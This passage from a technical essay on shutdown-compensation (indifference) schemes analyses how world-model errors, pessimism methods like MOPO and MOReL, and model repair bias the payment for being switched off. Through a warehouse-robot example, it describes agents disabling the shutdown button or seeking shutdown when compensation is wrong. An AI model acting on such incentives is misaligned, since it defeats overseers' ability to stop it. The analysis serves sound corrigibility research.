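This works if the presses are random. Suppose a conveyor runs smoothly on half the days, when the robot can deliver 12 more parcels, and jams on the other half, when it can deliver only 4. The robot's model has no information about the conveyor. With random presses, the uninterrupted runs average 8 points, which matches the average value of the work that shutdown prevents. But if an operator notices the jams and shuts the robot down on those days, every uninterrupted run yields 12 points. The model then learns a continuation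 value of 12, and the compensation for each shutdown is 8 points too high.

The error reverses if the operator presses the button on the smooth days, perhaps because the robot drives too fast on those days. The uninterrupted runs then earn 4 points, so the compensation is 8 points too low. Both cases are realistic, since people switch machines off when work is going badly but also need to stop an agent that scores well on its reward while doing harm.

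In a state where someone always shuts the agent down, there are no uninterrupted runs to learn from. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, studied a simple problem with a similar gap. An agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine but has records of only one, which pays out half the time. Across reward models trained on these records, predictions varied little for the recorded arm and about ten times as much for the other. The continuation value after a shutdown may be easier to predict than the unrecorded arm's payout, because the agent may have kept working in similar states.

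Experience would normally expose a bad prediction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that a learned model lacks this trial-and-error correction where data are scarce. If an agent can foresee wrong compensation, the error also influences which data it collects:

- If V̂_c is too high, the agent seeks shutdown and doesn't find out what continuing would earn, so the error remains.
- If V̂_c is too low, the agent avoids shutdown, keeps working and can correct the estimate.
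- If V̂_s is too low, the agent seeks shutdown and can observe its true value.
- If V̂_s is too high, the agent avoids shutdown, so the error remains.

Overestimates of both values therefore tend to persist. These overestimates have opposite effects on the compensation, so the net effect depends on which value has the larger errors. An agent that plans with the same estimates that set its compensation has no such motive, and its choices about the button would not filter the errors this way.

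### A long future and a short one

The warehouse robot might work for thousands of steps if it continues but need only five to park. The simulation lemma shows how much this difference can matter. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in research on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a sharper version.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model predicts them correctly, and let e again be the model error. At each step, the model may assign a probability of up to e to the wrong next states, and all the reward that follows may then be wrong. With n steps in total, an error at the first step can affect n − 1 later rewards, an error at the second can affect n − 2, and so on. Adding these up gives the older bound on the error in a policy's value:

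e × n(n − 1) / 2

This grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For long runs it is too pessimistic, because it keeps adding misplaced probability even after the total has passed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, which gives

n − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ] / e

The table shows both bounds for a model error of 0.001. They are lower than the earlier figures for discounted rewards because each run now ends at a fixed step.

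| Steps predicted | Older bound, in points | Sharper bound, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 |
| 5,000 | 12,497.5 | 4,006.7 |

At 5,000 steps, the older bound on the error is more than twice the maximum reward the agent could collect. The sharper bound still allows an error of about 80 percent of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr prove that their discounted bound is exact, and an example like theirs reaches the limit here too. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down permanently at each step, but its model has never seen a breakdown. Over 1,000 steps, the model predicts 1,000 points but the robot would earn about 632, so V̂_c is about 368 points too high. If the model instead predicts these breakdowns and they never happen, V̂_c is too low by the same amount.

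The lemma therefore limits the size of the error but not its direction. An overestimate seems more likely if the training data come mostly from normal operation, because they will lack rare failures. The figures are again worst cases.

The shutdown branch can be less accurate per step and still contribute little error. If shutdowns are so rare that the model error in that branch is 0.1, a hundred times larger than in the longer branch, the error bound over five steps is only about 0.9 points. Errors in predicted rewards also matter more for the longer branch. A reward estimate that is 0.01 points too high at every step adds 10 points over 1,000 steps but only 0.05 over five.

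Some shutdowns take much longer than five steps. A system that controls a chemical plant might need hours to stop it safely, and an agent that has built other machines may have to recall them. The bound also scales with the size of the rewards, so a single large reward or penalty for the way the agent shuts down could make V̂_s the less reliable of the two values.

### The best of many noisy plans

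A search that keeps the highest of several noisy scores overestimates V_c, as in the earlier example with four plans. Suppose the warehouse robot compares 100 routes, each truly worth 40 points, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so V̂_c averages about 45.

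The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, from about 0.56 standard deviations for two plans to 1.5 for ten and 3.2 for a thousand. With 1,000 routes, V̂_c would be about 6.5 points too high. If V̂_s were correct, this error would exceed the 5-point margin within which the robot had no reason to use either of its tricks to influence the button.

If each plan's estimate is right on average, taking the maximum can't make V̂_c too low on average, because the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan, which is correct on average.

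Shutdown involves much less choice, and a robot with one parking procedure has none. With two procedures and the same noise, V̂_s would be about 1.1 points too high, which would offset only a small part of the error in V̂_c. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition has the same asymmetry, because only its first term is a maximum over policies.

The example exaggerates the effect in two ways. Real plans share many steps, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for 100 plans falls by half, to about 1.25 standard deviations. The overestimate also falls if a few plans are clearly better than the rest, because noise then seldom changes which plan scores highest. A planner with accurate scores may even underestimate V_c if it searches too little and misses the best plan.

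The agent may also be unable to earn the maximum. Lobel and Parr show that an agent following the policy that looks best in a flawed model can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice the simulation lemma's bound. With a model error of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to about 9.6 points. If an agent that falls short received exactly the value of the best possible policy at shutdown, it would get more from shutting down than from continuing. Uninterrupted runs don't show what the best policy would earn, because they only record what the agent's own policy earns.

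### Values that training never updates

Systems that use short rollouts, such as TD-MPC2, estimate the rewards beyond the rollout with a learned value function. Training such a function on its own estimates for later states, as Q-learning and Sarsa do, is called bootstrapping.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in how many systems combined bootstrapping with short rollouts. These systems learned from a fixed set of recorded data, without acting in the real environment. They started each rollout from a recorded state and stopped it after a few steps to keep model errors from building up. Some states could therefore appear only at the end of a rollout. The systems never updated the values of these states, but used them to update the values of earlier states.

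Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The estimated values of these states are arbitrary and could as easily be too low as too high. But the policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values, so it moves toward the overestimated states. Each update then passes the error back to the states before them. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 95 percent of an error at the end of a five-step rollout reaches the start.

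Sims and colleagues separated this flaw from errors in the world model by replacing the learned model with the environment's true dynamics and keeping the short rollouts. If model errors were the only problem, scores should have improved. The table shows the scores of MOBILE, a leading method at the time, on simulated walking robots, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The dataset names describe the quality of the recorded behaviour.

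| Robot and dataset | Score with learned model | Score with true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

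Five of the nine scores fell below 20, although two of the Halfcheetah scores barely changed. MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL differ in how they penalise model uncertainty. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty to penalise, so all three reduce to the same procedure and the failures apply to each.

When Sims and colleagues used a learned model without any penalty, the estimated values also exploded, rising beyond 10 billion on one Walker2d dataset. Values that large would require predicted rewards of about 100 million per step. The model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones, so the world model was not the source of the overestimate.

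A simpler test confirmed the cause. Sims and colleagues trained an agent to move around a two-dimensional plane, again with the true dynamics, but used 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. The agent improved at first, then began to head for edge-of-reach states, which it could reach only at the end of a rollout. Eventually it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary one of these states. When the researchers supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4 percent of the states sampled in training, the agent learned the task.

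For compensation, this means that even a system with a perfect world model could produce an absurdly high V̂_c.

Later research has tried to rely less on the value function. Ni and colleagues let each rollout continue until the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, often for several hundred steps. After 500 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, less than 1 percent of an error in the final value carries back to the value estimated at the start. With the highest threshold, their agents had an average score of 80.1 on twelve walking-robot datasets. When they lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier, the average fell to 69.6, then 45.1, then 22.5. The agents with the lowest scores severely overestimated their values. On four maze tasks, however, the same change lowered the average only from 43.2 to 32.7.

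Longer rollouts again let model errors compound. In one of Ni and colleagues' tests, the model's predicted states diverged after about ten steps without a technique that keeps its internal signals within a fixed range. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which short rollouts accumulate errors from bootstrapping but rollouts must stay short enough to limit model errors. *VPFlow* (2026) avoids bootstrapping by training on the returns recorded in the data, but an agent has no such record of what it would have earned after a shutdown.

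As is common in this field, Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished agents in the true environment, so their scores don't show how well the method would work without such tests.

Bootstrapping affects V̂_s much less than V̂_c. The episode ends once the robot has parked, so the value of everything afterwards is zero. When a rollout stops partway through the robot's work, V̂_c depends on an estimate of the value of what remains.

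Real shutdowns can also leave some values untrained, because they cut the agent's recorded experience short. If the agent is always shut down on reaching a state, that state appears in the data only as the end of a run. The system may then use that state's value to update the values of earlier states without ever updating it. Sims and colleagues note that truncated records can cause this problem in systems without a world model.

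A designer who tried to prevent this by recording a shutdown as the end of the episode would train the value function to assign no value to the work that the shutdown interrupted. If state B is worth 8 points and half of all visits end in immediate shutdown, V̂_c would settle at 4, and the compensation would be too low.

### When errors cancel

Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for Sarsa shows how shared errors can cancel. It compares two updated estimates that differ only in the agent's next action. Both contain the old estimate and the reward for the step just taken. If the old estimate is 20 points too high and the learning rate is 0.1, both updated estimates are 18 points too high, which doesn't affect the correction. Only errors in the values of the two next actions still affect it.

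The errors in the two values can also plausibly cancel when the two futures are similar. If shutdown means a five-minute pause, the robot will do almost the same work afterwards as it would have done without the pause, so overestimating its afternoon deliveries would raise both values by nearly the same amount. After a permanent shutdown there are no afternoon deliveries, so the error affects only V̂_c.

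Using one neural network for both estimates may help, because both then depend on the same internal description of the state. But a mistake in that description can affect the two estimates unequally. If the network wrongly reads the robot's battery as full, it might overestimate the value of deliveries by 10 points and the value of parking by 1, which leaves an error of 9 points in the compensation. If the network places the robot too close to the parcels and too far from the charging bay, it will overestimate V_c and underestimate V_s, and the two errors will add up in the compensation.

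The standard formula for the spread of a difference shows what cancellation requires. If the errors in V̂_c and V̂_s have standard deviations σ_c and σ_s and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the compensation error is

√(σ_c² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_cσ_s)

Correlated errors largely cancel only if they are also similar in size. If both standard deviations are 5 points, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the errors from 7.1 points to 2.2. But if σ_c is 10 and σ_s is 1, the same correlation reduces it only from 10.0 to 9.1, and a perfect correlation would reduce it only to 9.

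For a permanent shutdown, the errors are unlikely to be similar in size. In the earlier example with a model error of 0.001, the bound was 368 points for 1,000 steps of work and 0.01 for five steps of parking, so the parking error could cancel at most 0.01 points of the work error. The overestimates from selection and bootstrapping also arise mainly in V̂_c. Missing outcomes make the errors less likely to be correlated, because the agent learns V_c from runs without a shutdown and V_s from runs with one.

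| Source of error | Direction it favours in the compensation | What can reverse or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | Depends on why people press the button. Overestimates of V_c survive if the agent seeks shutdown | People press the button when the agent's prospects are unusually good |
| Unequal horizons | Neither in theory. Probably too high if the data lack rare failures | The model predicts failures that don't happen, or shutdown itself takes many steps |
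| Taking a maximum | Too high | The planner searches too little, or shutdown offers as many noisy plans as continuing |
| Bootstrapping from untrained values | Too high once the policy seeks out overestimated states | Rollouts are long, or the system records shutdowns as worthless endings |

Compensation therefore seems more likely to be too high than too low, at least for agents that search widely, work for a long time and shut down quickly. The argument is strongest for selection and bootstrapping, which turn errors in either direction into overestimates.

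## What pessimism does to the compensation

Because planners tend to find states where V̂_c is too high, a designer might lower the estimate wherever the model is uncertain, which researchers call pessimism. It is a common protection against model exploitation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't check its model by acting. In a shutdown design, pessimism could steer the planner away from states with inflated compensation, or it could reduce the compensation itself. It is fairly good at steering but a poor way to set the compensation, because it makes estimates too low on purpose and an agent is indifferent only if the compensation is exact.

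### MOPO: a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward that the model predicts:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that error counts. The method has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the recorded data. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
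2. Start short rollouts from recorded states. At each step the policy chooses an action, and one network, picked at random, supplies the next state and reward.
3. Find the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts for that step, multiply it by λ, and subtract the result from the reward.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then return to step 2.

The guarantee has one main condition: u must be at least as large as the model's true one-step error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such an estimate admissible. A policy's penalised value in the model is then never higher than its true value. For the policy π̂ that MOPO learns, and any other policy π, they prove that

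J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ × ε(π)

where J is true value and ε(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along π's rollouts in the model. MOPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. The penalised model can still misrank policies, so this doesn't rule out exploitation as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it, but it limits how much the agent can lose.

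The theory requires large penalties. With rewards of at most 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. If u is only 0.001 at every step, the penalties add up to 9.9 points, when the most the agent could collect is 100.

The version that Yu and colleagues tested doesn't meet the condition, since nothing guarantees that a predicted standard deviation exceeds the true error. They treat λ as a setting for the user to choose. Compared with five other methods on twelve datasets from simulated walking robots, MOPO had the highest average score on six. The penalty mattered most when the task required new behaviour. In one test, the data showed a robot running and the new reward was for jumping. The average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, although the results without it varied enormously between runs. A penalty based on the true model error, taken from the simulator,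 gave 3,819, so the estimated uncertainty worked about as well as the true error.

### MOReL: a halting state for the unknown

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty:

1. Train several networks on the recorded data, each from a different random start.
2. For each state and action, measure the largest disagreement between any two networks' predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, mark the pair as unknown.
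3. Build a modified model in which every unknown action leads to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and loses κ points there at every step.
4. Plan in the modified model.

In the theoretical version, a state and action count as known only if the predicted next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true ones. Let R be the largest possible reward or loss per step, set κ equal to R, and assume that the designer knows the starting states. A policy's value in the modified model can then exceed its true value by at most

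2γαR / (1 − γ)²

It can fall below the true value by that amount plus

2R / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.0001. For a policy that takes an unknown action after 50 steps, the value in the modified model could be about 2 points too high or about 123 points too low.

That imbalance helps a planner. MOReL had the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. On the twelve datasets that Yu and colleagues used, its average score was 64.4, against 36.6 for MOPO. When Kidambi and colleagues planned in the learned model without HALT, performance on three of four robots fell after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one.

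Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the rollout. The methods are otherwise similar, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that designers can combine them.

### Uncertainty estimates rank errors better than they measure them

Both methods assume that the model is uncertain where it is wrong. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes error and uncertainty as typically highly correlated outside the recorded data. The correlation is weaker in some of the cases that matter most here. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues trained policies without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed these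 policies' simulated steps in the true simulator and compared the model's errors with its uncertainty.

On a one-legged robot, the rank correlation was 0.73 for MOPO's measure and 0.75 for MOReL's, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. On a two-legged robot it was 0.58 for both, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 on recordings of the same robot under other policies. A designer who checked the measures only on recorded behaviour would have overestimated how well they detect exploitation.

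*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes how well disagreement between networks ranks a world model's errors from how well it predicts their size. The study tests the world model of a four-legged robot from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses disagreement among five networks as a penalty, as in MOPO. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. If the disagreement also had the right scale, about 68 percent of errors would lie within one standard deviation, but the errors were far larger than the disagreement implied.

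| Steps predicted | Errors within one standard deviation | Factor needed to reach 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |

At 368 steps, the factor was 42. A larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall, but not for one that grows with the horizon.

Singh attributes part of the problem to what the networks share. They have 89 percent of their parameters in common, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also all continue from the same averaged prediction at each step, so their disagreement doesn't build up as the error does. When each network continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

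Rescaling also helped, within limits. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This restored coverage for the one-standard-deviation range, but at 100 steps the two-standard-deviation range contained 84 percent of errors instead of 95. On recordings outside the models' training data, the factors gave acceptable coverage in 72 of 180 tests. The study covers one robot with one gait, trains no policy, and measures errors in predicted states instead of values. Still, it suggests that disagreement can identify the worse of two states without showing how much to deduct from the compensation.

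### Penalising the planner

A planner mainly needs to rank its options correctly. In the original two-state example, the model's estimate for A is correct at 10 points, but its estimate for B is 14 instead of 8. Suppose the model is slightly uncertain about A and very uncertain about B, so the penalties are 1 and 6. A planner that subtracts them gets 9 for A and 8 for B, so it stays in A. It would make the same choice if the designer multiplied both penalties by any number above 0.8.

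The planner has to subtract the penalty whether or not shutdown comes. MOPO subtracts it step by step, so a planner that used MOPO directly might predict that shutdown would stop the penalties. If the compensation were still based on the unpenalised estimates, the planner would expect 8 points from working in B and 14 from being shut down there. If p is the chance of shutdown, B would be worth 8 + 6p and A would be worth 9 + p, so the planner would go to B whenever p exceeded 1/5. It would gain from shutdown even in A, where the model was right. Subtracting the whole penalty on arrival avoids this.

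The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it is based on the planner's uncertainty or the estimator's. Suppose a frozen estimator still sets the compensation in B at 14 after the planner has learned that work there is worth 8. The planner is no longer uncertain about B, so a penalty based on its own model disappears, but one based on the estimator's uncertainty would remain. If that penalty subtracts 6 points on arrival, B is worth 2 + 6p, which is never more than 8, while A is worth 9. If the agent triggered its own shutdown in B at a loss of 1 point, it would end up with 7. The penalty works as long as it is at least as large as the excess compensation, which is 6 points here.

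A penalty can also come too late to change the agent's route. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, object that earlier methods assess uncertainty one step at a time. Their planner scores each candidate action by its predicted reward minus its predicted uncertainty, summed over several steps, so its rollouts turn away before they reach an uncertain region. But when their agent acts in the real environment, it adds the uncertainty as a bonus, to collect data where the model is poor and the predicted reward is high. COPlanner nearly halved the real experience that existing methods needed. An agent with shutdown compensation that explored this way would seek out the places where its compensation was most likely to be too high.

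No penalty for uncertain dynamics catches an error that comes from somewhere else, such as the untrained values in the edge-of-reach study.

### Lowering the payment

A designer could subtract the same penalties from the compensation, which would then be 9 points in A and 8 in B. Suppose the planner correctly predicts both its work and its compensation. In B, the compensation error g falls from 6 to zero, which removes the excess. In A, the compensation was correct at 10 points and is now 1 point too low. The agent therefore expects 10 − p points in A and will give up as much as p points to prevent shutdown. If p is 0.5 and disabling the button loses it 0.2 points, it disables the button.

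Changing the size of the penalties doesn't solve the problem. The table multiplies both penalties by the same number, and its third column shows what a planner using the penalised estimates chooses.

| Multiple of the penalties | Payment in A and B | Planner's choice | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 14 | B | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 and 11 | B | −0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 and 8 | A | −1 | 0 |
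| 2 | 8 and 2 | A | −2 | −6 |

The payment in A is correct only without a penalty, and the payment in B is correct only with the full penalty. The planner goes to A in both of the last two rows, so a designer who chose λ by looking at the planner's performance could not tell them apart. In the last row, an agent that foresees the payments would lose 6 points if someone shut it down in B.

Pessimism limits a value from only one side, but indifference requires the compensation to equal the continuation value. An ordinary planner that underestimates a state misses an opportunity, whereas a designer who underestimates the continuation value makes the agent lose value when it is shut down. Holtman considers a shutdown-averse agent more dangerous than a shutdown-seeking one, so setting the compensation low is not the cautious choice.

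When compensation is pessimistic, the agent can lose more from shutdown than the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that, with an admissible u, a policy's true value lies within the total penalty of its value in the model. If the model's estimate is 14 and the penalty is 6, the true value can be anywhere from 8 to 20. If it were 20 and the designer set the compensation at the pessimistic 8, the agent would lose 12 points by being shut down.

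### Two low estimates can make a high payment

Compensation is the difference V_c − V_s, so pessimistic estimates of both values don't necessarily give a pessimistic estimate of the compensation. Suppose pessimistic estimates put the warehouse robot's V_c at 38 instead of 40 and its V_s at −7 instead of 5, because the model was trained on few shutdowns and its predictions about parking are uncertain. Both estimates are below the true values, yet the compensation is 45, which is 10 points too high.

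To ensure that the compensation isn't too large, a designer needs a low estimate of V_c and a high estimate of V_s. If the robot's V_s is at most 6, compensation of 38 − 6 = 32 meets this requirement. The designer can get the high estimate by adding MOPO's penalty to the predicted rewards for shutdown instead of subtracting it.

This cap may be much lower than necessary, because it ignores errors that the two values share. Suppose the designer has two candidate models. One predicts 40 points for working and 5 for parking. The other adds a 12-point bonus at the end of the shift in either case, so it predicts 52 and 17. The lowest V_c minus the highest V_s is 40 − 17 = 23, but the compensation is 35 under either model.

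A better cap is the smallest difference that any single model gives. It resembles the approach in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), which evaluates a policy under the worst model in a set of plausible ones instead of subtracting an explicit penalty. The cap is reliable only if one of the models is accurate enough. Even then, it only keeps the compensation from being too large.

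### Using the same pessimistic values for planning

The planner could use the pessimistic values too. It would then expect 9 points in A and 8 in B, with or without shutdown, so it would go to A and have no reason to touch the button. This is the best use of pessimism in a shutdown design, because it steers the planner and keeps the expected overpayment ĝ at zero.

The arrangement is hard to maintain once the agent acts in the real environment, because the agent tends to earn more than a pessimistic model predicts. In A, for example, it earns 10 points from work instead of the predicted 9. If the planner's estimate and the one used to set the compensation rise to 10 together, the agent remains indifferent. If the compensation comes from a frozen estimator, the planner expects 10 from work and 9 from shutdown, so ĝ is −1. Training the policy directly on the points it receives would have the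 same effect, since runs without a press would score higher.

Some systems are designed to vary their level of pessimism. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains several policies on recorded data, each with a different level of pessimism, then chooses among them based on the state as the agent acts. If the compensation were calculated with one fixed level of pessimism, the agent's incentive to cause or avoid shutdown would change whenever the method switched policies.

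Pessimistic payments also depend on when the agent gathers evidence. In the earlier sensor example, B is equally likely to be worth 20 points or 8, and a penalty of 6 reduces the payment from 14 to 8. A perfect sensor would remove the uncertainty, so the payment after a reading would be 20 or 8, or 14 on average. An agent that values its work at the average would lose 6 points if it were shut down before the reading and nothing if it were shut down afterwards. It therefore has a motive to delay shutdown until it has read the sensor. It would have no such motive if the payment were based on the plain average.

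This is a reason to prefer methods that average over plausible models. Ni and colleagues take this Bayesian approach instead of using explicit conservatism. They do so to improve planning, but an estimate without a built-in downward bias is also a better starting point for compensation. It can still be wrong in a particular state, as the estimate for B was.

### Paying within an interval

If designers can't calculate the correct compensation C exactly, they may still be able to show that it lies in an interval of width w. Any compensation they choose from that interval is wrong by at most w. An agent that can prevent a shutdown of probability p then gains at most p × w by doing so, and the same limit applies to the extra compensation it can expect from moving to a state where it is overcompensated. If it can make shutdown certain, it gains at most (1 − p) × w.

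Setting the compensation at the middle of the interval halves these limits. Suppose the warehouse robot's V_c is between 38 and 44, and its V_s is between 4 and 6. The correct compensation is between 38 − 6 = 32 and 44 − 4 = 40, so w is 8. The pessimistic compensation of 32 could be 8 points too low. The midpoint, 36, is wrong by at most 4 points, which is within the 5-point margin where neither of the robot's tricks for influencing the button is worthwhile.

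It is hard to get an interval that is both narrow and reliable. With a total penalty of 9.9 points, as in the MOPO calculation, the interval for a policy's value is about 20 points wide, before adding any uncertainty about V_s. Intervals based on disagreement between networks are narrower, but Singh's results suggest that the true value may often lie outside them.

Rescaling such intervals on recorded data doesn't fully solve this. Singh notes that the statistical guarantee requires the recordings used for fitting to be interchangeable with the later cases. A planner that chooses states for their compensation breaks that condition. Even if the intervals were correct in 95 percent of ordinary states, the planner could choose a state from the other 5 percent.

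Designers can at least use wide intervals to identify where the compensation is unreliable. They could make the planner avoid states where w is more than twice the error they can tolerate, and set the compensation to the middle of the interval elsewhere. For the warehouse robot, the limit on w would be 10 points. Designers could adapt MOReL's threshold for this by applying it to uncertainty about the compensation instead of disagreement about the next state. The robot would lose any good work it could have done in the excluded states, and it might still enter one by accident.

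### HALT is not shutdown

MOReL's HALT state exists only in the planner's model, where it represents ignorance about what would happen next. It resembles shutdown because the agent stops there and can do nothing more, but a real shutdown has consequences that a designer can observe, such as a robot parked in its charging bay.

In planning, the exact value of HALT matters little as long as it is low enough to keep the agent away. In a compensation formula, it would directly change the amount of compensation. With a loss of 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, HALT is worth −100 points. If a designer used that as the shutdown value, the warehouse robot's compensation would be 40 − (−100), or 140 points. The robot would also earn 5 points for parking, so it would get 145 points for shutting down, compared with 40 for carrying on.

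The same thing could happen even if no one confuses the two states. If the recorded data contain few shutdowns, the networks may make conflicting predictions about the parking procedure, and MOReL would then mark it as unknown and send it to HALT. The safeguard against overestimating the value of work would then make the compensation for shutdown far too large.

The error reverses if every way of continuing soon leads to an unknown action. V̂_c is then close to −100, and the compensation becomes a penalty of about 105 points. If both futures lead to HALT immediately, the two values cancel and the robot receives nothing, which is 35 points too little. A designer who uses MOReL for planning therefore needs to represent real shutdown as a separate state with its own predicted reward, and to record enough shutdowns for the model to treat that state as known.

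## Repairing the model or removing the learned difference

Pessimism lowers a wrong model's predictions without fixing the model. A designer could instead correct the model, so that V̂_c comes closer to V_c, or choose a scheme in which the agent's attitude to shutdown doesn't depend on subtracting one learned value from another. Attempts to correct models have had mixed results, and they work poorly for futures that a shutdown cut off. Schemes that drop the learned difference protect the shutdown button better, but a planner can still exploit model errors when it plans its ordinary work.

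### Retraining on the planner's own plans

If a planner finds plans that work only in its model, an obvious repair is to carry out those plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested this on DINO-WM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues studied. Their planner follows the model's gradient, adjusting a sequence of actions so that the predicted final state moves closer to a goal. The retraining has three steps:

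1. Take the start and end of a recorded expert trajectory, and let the planner look for actions that lead from one to the other.
2. Run those actions in a simulator of the true environment.
3. Add the resulting trajectory to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat.

They also tried adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It makes the small changes to a recorded state and action that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the changed inputs. The table shows how often each planner reached the goal.

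| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained on its plans | Gradient planner, adversarial training | CEM planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining on planned trajectories helped on only one of the three tasks. On PointMaze, the gap between the predicted and real distance to the goal grew as the gradient planner kept searching, and retraining didn't reduce it. CEM had almost no gap there, which fits the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues measured for the same model, task and planner. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause. They think the gradient planner gets stuck because the predicted result changes too erratically as the actions change. Adversarial training made the predicted result change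 more smoothly and reduced the gap.

A smoother model might not give more accurate compensation. Adversarial training alters the action slightly but keeps the recorded next state as the target, even though the altered action would lead to a slightly different state. The model therefore learns to predict the same outcome for similar actions, which may help a planner search but leave its value estimates slightly wrong.

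Retraining on planned trajectories could in principle reveal what a shutdown prevented, because a simulator can continue from the moment of shutdown. But a designer with an accurate simulator could use it to calculate V_c directly and wouldn't need the learned model. Agrawal and colleagues call the need for a simulator a major drawback in realistic settings.

### Correcting the model with preferences

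Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose a way to correct a model without carrying out any plans. A person compares two sequences and picks the more physically realistic one. If L(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence σ, the method assumes that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp[L(σ₂) − L(σ₁)])

Training then adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. The person has to judge how realistic each run is and ignore how successful it is, because someone who picked the more successful run in a maze might choose one in which the agent passes through a wall.

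Each choice carries little information, so the method needed about a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions when comparisons were selected at random. RENEW therefore concentrates its comparisons on states where several networks disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10×10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while random comparisons raised it to 93.2 percent. In 20×20 mazes, RENEW raised the share from 87.9 to 94.9 percent. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while random comparisons made it worse.

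These labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, and each comparison covered a single step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty, but didn't test whether a planner exploited the repaired model less. Even 97.2 percent accuracy leaves room for exploitation. If errors occurred at random, about 24 percent of 50-step rollouts would be free of them, and the share would be lower for a planner that looks for errors.

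One advantage of using preferences for shutdown compensation is that a person can judge a predicted future that nobody will observe. If the model predicts that the warehouse robot will drive through a shelf that afternoon, the person can reject the prediction even though someone shut the robot down at noon. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious physical mistakes. A person can't tell by looking whether the robot would have found 40 parcels or 52, or whether it breaks down once in 1,000 steps or never. The failing plans on Wall would also be hard to spot, because their predicted outcomes looked like ordinary scenes.

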